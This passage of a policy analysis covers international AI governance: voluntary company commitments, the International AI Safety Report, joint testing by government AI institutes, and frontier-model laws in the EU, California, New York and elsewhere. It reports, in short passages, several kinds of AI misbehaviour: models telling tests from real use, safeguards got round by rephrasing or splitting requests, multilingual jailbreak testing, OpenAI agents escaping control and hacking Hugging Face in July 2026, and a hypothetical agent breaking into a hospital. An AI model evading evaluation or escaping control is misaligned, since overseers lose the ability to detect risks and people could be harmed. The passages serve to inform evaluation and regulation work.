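Anthropic answers with links, which creates a further problem because the company can update the linked pages after filing its report. By June 2026, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, part of the website the answers refer to, described a separate framework for complying with a new Californian law. A reader who follows the link today learns Anthropic's current policy, which may be more useful, but can't easily tell what the company was reporting in April 2025.

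### The White House commitments

The best study of whether companies keep voluntary promises covers an earlier set, the eight commitments that fifteen companies made to the White House in 2023. Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments include red-teaming models, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, helping people recognise AI-generated content and reporting publicly on what the models can do.

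Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. For example, the three indicators for the commitment on model weights were whether the company has security practices for the weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, contained enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

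The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%, though Apple had had only five months. Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is too high to fit its company scores.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

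The table combines these scores with the two international channels for ten well-known developers.

| | Hiroshima report, first version | Hiroshima report, version 2.0 | Seoul framework by March 2025 | White House score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 83% |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Google | Yes | Apparently | Yes | 77% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 73% |
| Amazon | Yes | Pledged | Yes | 67% |
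| Meta | No | No | Yes | 67% |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes | 43% |
| Apple | No | No | Did not sign | 13% |
| Mistral AI | No | Pledged | No | Did not sign |
| xAI | No | No | Draft | Did not sign |

Largely the same companies report the most each time. This fits the view that voluntary schemes mainly record what willing companies were already doing. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven companies to sign had an average score of 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. They suspect that the early signatories' practices were closer to the commitments from the start. If so, the scores are weak evidence about whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour.

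The score measures what a company has published, so a zero could mean that the company did nothing or that it did the work without publishing evidence. The companies had not promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. They have the strongest case for withholding information about the security of model weights, since a detailed description of the defences would help a thief. But they could still confirm that a programme exists without explaining how to defeat it, and at least one company met each of the three indicators with a public document.

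High scores can mislead too. The average score for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images automatically received full marks. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues chose to give credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct seemed to contradict it.

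Disclosure scores are still useful for comparing companies on the same terms and for showing where there is no public evidence that a company kept a promise. They also put pressure on companies that is easy to act on, since a company can raise its score just by publishing what it already does. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies report on their actions within a set period, such as six months. The Hiroshima framework now provides regular reporting, which the White House never arranged, but it still lets each company decide what counts as evidence.

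## Building common tests and a common account of the risks

A duty to test models for dangerous abilities does little good if each country measures those abilities differently. One government's testers might report that a model can carry out a cyberattack while another's report that the same model can't. The summits led to two institutions meant to deal with this. The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it might cause, and a network of government institutes tries to agree on how to test models. If the institutes succeed, countries could eventually accept each other's AI safety tests, as they already do with chemical tests.

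### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park asked for the report in November 2023. Britain commissioned it, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), and Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Yoshua Bengio chairs the project. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before a summit.

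More than 30 people, mostly from universities and non-profits, wrote the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments take part through an advisory panel, with members nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers have the final say on the content. AI developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, also comment on drafts. The report makes no policy recommendations.

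Under this arrangement, governments can't delete findings they dislike, but they aren't committed to the findings either. For example, China nominated a panel member, but that doesn't mean it accepts what the report says about losing control of AI.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI was improving quickly but unevenly, and that evidence for several risks was growing. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks. Safeguards had improved, though users could still get round some by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

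For the testing institutes, the most important conclusion is that testing has become harder. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Better agreement between institutes would not solve this, because they could all measure the same misleading behaviour.

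The report's evidence stops in December 2025, and some of it was soon out of date. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face. The incident may not meet the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that nobody has a clear way to regain it, but it shows the risk of relying on an annual review.

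The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, although Bengio said it had commented on earlier drafts. The Commerce Department, whose name had appeared on the 2025 edition, gave no explanation. The US had no nominee on the advisory panel, but researchers at American universities helped write the text. The report can continue without American support, so the practical damage is small, but a common account of the risks carries less weight when the government with the most influence over frontier developers does not support it.

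The 2026 edition also leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which its predecessor covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. This is partly because the UN now has its own scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers a wider range of subjects, including human rights, the economy and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The division of labour is sensible, but it leaves governments with two accounts of the risks to read instead of one.

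### The network and its changing names

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, with the United States as chair. DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, which had supported the idea at Seoul, take part only through the EU, and China is not a member.

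After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as co-ordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The new name reflected the Network's shift in focus to the science of evaluation, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes.

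The British and American institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their own names. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Observers took this to mean that it would not work on bias or free speech.

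The American institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes the label as part of an effort to change how people see the technology.

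The centre is part of NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mission, which includes testing for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses models from rival countries for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence. It is also meant to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

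The two institutes still worry about much the same weapons and attacks, so they have good reason to compare methods, but they differ on what the results are for. A country that wants to base regulation on common tests now has a partner whose mission includes resisting some of that regulation.

### How one model gets several scores

The Network has run three joint tests, nearly all on models that anyone can download.

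| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Several, unnamed |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Harmful requests of five kinds | Agents handling private data, fraud and hacking |
| Languages | 14, for general knowledge | 10 | 9, for private data and fraud |
| Members taking part | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore, with input from others | All except the United States | All except the United States |

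The 2024 test used easy, well-known benchmarks because the aim was to see whether three institutes would get the same results. At first they didn't. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that on the maths problems Singapore scored the model at 89.9% and the Americans at 96.4%, though both had shown it the same eight worked examples. The institutes read each other's code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to the limit each had set on answer length and to how their software picked out the final number. After they corrected these, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

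The three reading comprehension scores differ because the institutes gave the model different amounts of help, and all three are legitimate. Britain gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. Singapore gave it basic instructions and four examples, and it scored 77.5. The United States asked it to reason step by step and spent longer refining the instructions, and it scored 82.7. The institutes responded by recording their choices and reporting a range of scores. They also discussed registering their methods in advance, so that nobody could adjust a test after seeing the result.

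The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task one time in five, and each attempt is independent. An institute that allows one attempt will give it a success rate of 20%. An institute that allows ten attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will give it about 89%, because the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%. If both governments treated a model as dangerous at 50%, only the one whose institute allowed a single attempt would clear it. The ten-attempt figure is probably the better guide to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, but a company that wants to release its model would prefer the one-attempt figure.

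Access to tools can also change how well a model does on a test. A model that can run code and see the error messages may solve problems it would get wrong if it could only write an answer. So a promise to hold back models above a certain threshold, which many companies make in their safety frameworks, means little unless it also specifies the test.

### Harmful requests in ten languages

In 2025, the institutes tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages, such as Kiswahili or Telugu. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe translating about 700 English prompts into nine other languages. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the whole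 test on one platform, which avoided some of the differences found in 2024. Japan and Australia repeated it in Japanese and Mandarin as a check.

Safeguards generally worked slightly less well outside English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In several languages the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions, so a simple count of refusals can mislead. These results are only indicative, since they rest on two models, a single run in most languages and few human reviewers.

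The more lasting lessons were about method. Literal translation was not enough, because a prompt full of English names or foreign references may not test what it was meant to. Vij and colleagues also compared human graders with an AI grader. They found the AI grader promising but recommended keeping people involved, especially for answers that are partly harmful.

The test had a political weakness too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines evaluation projects in Africa, calls Kenya's part in it "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers, but they did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. Singapore's control did make the results easier to compare. Kenya had a larger role in the next exercise, to which it and France contributed new tasks and tools.

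### Testing agents

The July 2025 test covered agents, which are harder to assess because they take many steps and use other software. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private data, with about 1,500 tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that in English the agents behaved safely about 40% of the time. The highest rate in any language was 57% for one model and 35% for the other, whereas the best results in the earlier, conversational test reached 99%. The tests used different models and subjects, so the size of the gap is unreliable, but the gap suggests that safeguards built for conversation don't carry over well to agents.

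Grading was a serious problem. The grades given by the two AI models that judged the agents differed from human grades about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient in most languages. Two institutes using different graders could therefore reach different conclusions about identical agent behavior.

For the hacking tasks, Britain, Australia and the EU agreed on identical settings, including ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time. Greater randomness in the answers made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Doubling the amount of text an agent could produce made almost no difference. The agents also ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so these faults may have caused some of the failures. UK AISI recommends trying out the settings on a few tasks first and checking that every task can be solved.

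These lessons fed into the Network's first agreed guidance, which its members completed in 2026 and presented in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and keeping logs. The guidance, which is for independent evaluators as well as governments, could make it easier to trust another country's tests, but it is voluntary. It also covers only how to measure a danger, so each government still decides how much danger is too much.

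### Whether the work has outlasted the politics

The technical work has continued despite disputes that stopped governments agreeing on much else, though with less American involvement than in 2024. The United States missed the two joint tests held after Trump took office but did not leave the Network. It hosted the San Diego meeting, and UK AISI still listed it as a member at the time of the Seoul meeting. The Network's guidance also builds on an American document about automated testing.

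The United States has its own reasons for staying in the Network. NIST (2026) said that the American centre would use it to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. An international method based on American practice suits American companies. This need not be a problem for the other members as long as the method is sound, and self-interest may keep the United States in the Network more reliably than goodwill would.

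The American centre, however, is in poor shape. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of being hired, and the successor resigned after a few months. By August Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in November it still had only an acting head. It still publishes advice on method, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. But unless the centre shares its test results privately, which outsiders can't know, allies can't compare them with their own.

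Its independence is also in doubt. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to the national cyber director and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others hope the move will bring the centre more money and attention. Britain's institute moved to the prime minister's department in July 2026, so closeness to political leaders isn't unusual. The American arrangement is more worrying because the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its test results.

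The American and British institutes have better access to unreleased models than these troubles suggest. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the American centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, and renegotiated earlier ones. Britain has access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements are voluntary, so a company could presumably withdraw, but they give both institutes access that the Network's joint tests have mostly lacked.

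According to NIST, the two institutes used such access in December 2024 to run separate but complementary tests on OpenAI's o1 before its release, and gave the company their findings. This is the closest any members have come to the shared testing that the smaller group at Bletchley had in mind. Repeating it with more countries would require developers to trust more governments with their unreleased models, but it would give the Paris Call's signatories a practical starting point for the evaluation framework they have promised.

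## Carrying the principles into national law

Developers joined most of these tests and reporting schemes by choice. By December 2026, the European Union and California had made some of the same duties law, and New York was about to follow. Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and the US federal government still relied on guidance and voluntary cooperation, at least for companies that build frontier models.

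### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products that other companies build with them. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give business customers the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure and evaluate them, including with simulated attacks. The law presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though a provider can argue that its model is an exception.

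The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office can also demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

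Amendments to the EU's AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed the rules on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, until December 2027, and the rules on AI inside regulated products until August 2028. They left the duties on general-purpose models in place, although models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A code of practice from 2025 fills in the detail, including when to report an incident and when to bring in outside testers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it that year, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary. A company that follows it can cite this as evidence that it obeys the Act, but the Commission may still disagree. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that had not signed.

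Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator. The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Campaigners and researchers who wrote to EU leaders in November complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those declarations.

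### The United States

The US Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. Federal agencies publish guidance and test models by agreement with developers, so the binding rules come from the states.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. It places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers.

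New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same two thresholds, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from building, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the costs. In November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

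New York's law was once much stricter. The original text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Lawmakers replaced this with duties to disclose and report. But Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) shows that a developer also breaks the current law if it fails to follow its own framework. This gives some legal force to the promises companies made at Seoul. If a company's framework includes a promise to pause, New York can fine the company for not pausing, though the company can still rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did in 2026.

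Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill would have frozen state AI rules for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the freeze. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a three-year freeze, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their draft would also have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according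 to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Either draft would have gone further than California does on some points, so whether overriding state laws weakens the rules depends on what Congress replaces them with. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) argues that this could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

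### Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea

Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes the technology. It asks companies to co-operate with government policy but sets no penalties. The detail is in guidance. Rules for public purchasing, for example, require suppliers of generative AI to test their products before release and again after a major update. These rules bind only companies that sell to the government. But Japanese guidance may have more force than its legal form suggests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites an expert as saying that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

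Britain's Labour government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models but had not done so a year later, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. Britain still had no such regulation at the end of July 2026. Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding British provisions that bear on general-purpose AI. All are in laws on online safety and crime, and none applies to the developer of a model. The AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to give it and has no statutory powers.

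Canada's government introduced an AI bill in 2022, but it lapsed in January 2025. That leaves a voluntary code from 2023. An expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed said the code has little influence because the major frontier developers haven't signed it. The expert did not expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is to commercialise the technology.

South Korea, a democracy outside the G7, has gone further than any of these three. Its AI Framework Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to assess and manage risk. The strictest duties apply only to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, use state-of-the-art technology and could have a severe impact. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would count as a systemic risk in the EU but fall outside the special rules in South Korea, California and New York. In *The G7 and the future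 of AI governance*, Chan and Alden (2025) urged the G7 to agree on thresholds for sorting AI risks. Such an agreement might have prevented this kind of mismatch.

### Five duties compared

The table covers five duties from the Hiroshima code. "Binding" means that a law requires the duty, and "voluntary" means that a domestic code, guidance or testing scheme encourages it. The Hiroshima code itself doesn't count, because if it did, every G7 country would score "voluntary" on all five duties.

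| | Risk assessment | Outside testing | Incident reporting | Security | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding | Voluntary | Binding | Binding | Voluntary, except on training data |
| California | Binding | Voluntary | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Binding | Voluntary | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| United States, federal | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
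| Japan | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Canada | Voluntary | Voluntary | Absent | Voluntary | Voluntary |

None of these jurisdictions has made outside testing compulsory. California requires developers to explain to what extent they used outside evaluators, but a developer can answer that it used none. The EU comes closest, because its AI Office can test a model itself.

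The "binding" entries also impose different kinds of duties. European law requires providers to assess risk but leaves the method to them and the code. The American states mostly require a company to write its own rules, publish them and follow them. A weak framework could meet this requirement, though readers could at least see that it was weak.

### One incident, seven places

Suppose a large American developer sells a model in all these places. On Monday 4 January 2027 the developer learns that an agent running on the model has escaped its control, broken into a Belgian hospital's computers and caused a patient's death.

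| | Whom the developer must tell | Deadline | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days (19 January) | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | The state's new AI office, known as DIGIT | 72 hours (7 January) | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 10 days for a death under the code (14 January) | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
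| United States, federal | Nobody | None | None |
| Japan | Nobody, unless a public body bought the model | No fixed period | No fine |
| United Kingdom | Nobody under AI law | None | None |
| Canada | Nobody under AI law | None | None |

Both American states shorten the deadline if the agent is still running and more people could die. The developer must then alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the statute published by the New York State Senate. The European code allows only two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, which could include a hospital. The figures for New York's fines come from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

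South Korea's AI law creates no channel for reporting serious incidents either, though in July 2026 the government was consulting on a rule that might partly fill the gap. Under voluntary guidance, financial companies should tell their supervisor "immediately" about a serious AI failure.

Other laws might apply to the same event. European data protection law, for instance, gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, and the hospital would probably have to report one. But this duty covers an AI accident only if personal data leaked.

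The developer could write one report for both American states, but it would have to file it with each. The states' definitions of a critical safety incident are close, and a report that reached New York on 7 January would arrive twelve days before California's deadline. Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) makes New York's duties "cumulative" with those under any other law, so reporting to California doesn't satisfy New York's requirement. California's law lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, but no such rule exists.

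New York's office may pass reports on to "other governmental entities", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes that states share them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would move the rules from coherent towards interoperable, at least inside the United States. Nobody has tested whether the AI Office in Brussels would count as another governmental entity.

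The European report would take more work because the code requires the developer to add an analysis of the cause, send updates at least every four weeks while the problem lasts, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The two lists of harms also differ. A serious cybersecurity breach can be enough to require a report under the European code, whereas the American states mostly require one only for incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophe. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

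The difference mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Nobody died or was injured, so OpenAI could have argued that California's law did not require it to report the hack. The European Commission had a stronger claim to be told under EU law, but its enforcement powers had not yet taken effect. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the hack from a company's blog post.

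A company could warn Japan, Britain and Canada by copying them on one email, since they have no form to fill in, but the company decides whether to send it. None of these laws requires the EU, New York or California to warn the three countries.

### The map of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues examined how widely this pattern holds across the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier AI developer, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya. They excluded the United States and China because both host frontier developers. They also excluded all rules on defence and national security.

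Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from the original texts and counted a search that found nothing as a result. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each place. The final collection had 101 documents and 382 relevant provisions.

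The governments had chosen similar subjects, and sixteen of the twenty governments dealt with at least three of the four subjects. But only 85 provisions, or 22%, were in binding law. The EU and Brazil had more than half of those, and ten jurisdictions had none.

The weakness is clearest in testing. The study found 136 provisions on evaluation, of which six were binding. Ninety let the developer or user assess itself, and only thirty allowed for an independent assessor. Most named a kind of test without stating what result would count as a failure. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's could act on what it found.

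Incident reporting duties were rarer still, and half the jurisdictions had none of their own. Only three provisions anywhere set both a deadline and a penalty. Two were European, and the third was a rule for AI in Brazil's courts. Outside the EU, no developer was legally required to report a serious incident. No government had a body to combine reports from different companies, so the same fault could appear in several models without anyone noticing the pattern.

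Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments have converged on the form of their AI rules but diverged on how binding to make them. The evidence supports this, with some reservations. The researchers acknowledge that they built their categories partly from the AI Act and from OECD and G7 texts, so the EU was likely to score well and the shared subjects may look more uniform than they are. They also counted sections of text, which is a poor measure of how strict each section is. The paper is inconsistent about South Korea, since its summary states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers, while its detailed findings include one in the Korean act. These problems don't change the main result, because overturning it would require finding a great many binding laws.

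### Whether the agreements caused the laws

Japan provides the clearest example of a G7 text becoming national policy. In its 2024 guidelines for business, it told developers of advanced AI to follow the Hiroshima code, which the G7 had agreed less than six months earlier. But the guidelines are voluntary, and because Japan led the drafting of the code, one would expect it to resist less than any other member.

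The OECD's principles had a small effect on the EU's AI Act, which borrows the OECD's definition of an AI system. Most of the Act has other origins. The EU set up its expert group on AI in June 2018, almost a year before the OECD adopted its principles, and the Commission proposed the law in April 2021, two years before the Hiroshima process began. The origins of the chapter on general-purpose models are less clear. Negotiators settled that chapter in December 2023, about six weeks after the G7 published its code, and the EU took part in both negotiations, so either text could have influenced the other.

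Ritchie and colleagues show that British government guidance, including a 2023 framework on automated decisions, drew on the OECD principles for several years. British officials had helped to write those principles. Britain has preferred to leave AI to existing regulators since at least 2018, and no international agreement has changed that. Canada's bill and voluntary code both predate the Hiroshima code.

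The American state laws have a more local history. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report recommended the transparency and incident reporting that became SB 53. New York then rewrote its own law to resemble California's. In a bill amending the RAISE Act (New York State Senate), lawmakers said incident reporting was needed to inform public authorities promptly of emerging risks. The law also requires a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates "international standards", but lets the developer choose which ones (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026).

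Laws also spread without any agreement. The figure of 10²⁶ calculations appeared in an American executive order in October 2023, and later in the Californian, New York and Korean rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure remained in use elsewhere. Chile's government modelled its AI bill closely on the EU's, according to a Chilean expert who spoke to Schwab and colleagues. Switzerland seems content to rely on the reach of European law.

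People disagree about how far that reach extends. Some argue that the AI Act changes little outside Europe, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documents for Europe alone. Others argue that signatories will adopt the European code's safety measures worldwide, because the measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market would cost too much. The second view seems right for testing and security, which a company can hardly limit to one continent. The first is probably right for reports, as the hospital example suggests.

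If any international agreement shaped the American laws, it was most likely the commitments that companies made at Seoul in May 2024. California and New York both require a published framework with thresholds for severe risk, which the companies had promised at Seoul. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the state laws by the conservative think tank AEI, supports mandatory transparency partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. The link to Seoul is still uncertain, because some developers had frameworks before the summit and lawmakers may have copied those.

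## Checking whether governments kept their promises

No G7 statement or AI summit declaration provides for an inspector, so outsiders do most of the checking. The most systematic is the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, made up of academics, students and other volunteers. Every year since 1996, it has used public documents and news reports to report on whether G7 members kept their leaders' promises. Its reports cover the G7's own summits, so they leave out the AI summit declarations from Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

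### How the Toronto group scores a promise

After each summit the group picks 20 of the leaders' commitments to follow for a year. The leaders made 653 commitments at Hiroshima in 2023, 469 at Apulia in Italy in 2024 and 148 at Kananaskis in 2025. According to the G7 Research Group's *G7 France*, a book of articles for the Évian summit, the selection for Kananaskis reflected the range of subjects and the host's priorities, so the host has some influence over what the volunteers check.

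For each commitment, the analysts write a rule for what counts as keeping it. They give each of the eight members (the seven countries and the European Union) a score of +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance, or −1 for doing too little or acting against the promise. They then average the eight scores and convert the result to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%.

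Suppose five members score +1, two score 0 and one scores −1. The total is 5 + 0 − 1 = 4, and dividing by eight gives an average of +0.5. Adding 1 and halving the result gives 0.75, or 75%.

Suppose the leaders had made an easier promise, to "support" the same work rather than do it, and every government had acted exactly as it did. The two members with partial scores would earn +1, and the member that scored −1 would earn 0 because it had attended a couple of meetings. The total would rise to 7, the average to +0.875 and the percentage to 94%.

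The percentages are also easy to misread. If all eight members started work on a promise but none finished, the average would be 50%. An average of 75% could mean that six members complied fully and two did nothing. If one of those two were the United States, a promise about frontier developers would have largely failed, but the average gives every member equal weight. With only eight members, one of them moving up a single step adds about six points, which is the difference between 88% and 94%.

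### The scores for AI

At Apulia the leaders promised to try to make AI a force for inclusion and equal opportunity at work. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave +1 to any member that took at least four "strong actions", such as setting up a retraining programme, in the following eleven months. Members that took one to three strong actions, or at least four weak ones such as attending a meeting, scored 0. Seven members scored +1 and France scored 0, for an overall compliance score of 94%. The analysts chose the threshold of four strong actions, since the promise itself contains no number.

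Some of the evidence is more relevant than the rest. The evidence for Canada includes an investment in Ericsson's telecommunications research, and the evidence for the United States includes a subsidised chip factory in Indiana. Both create jobs but are only loosely related to equal opportunity.

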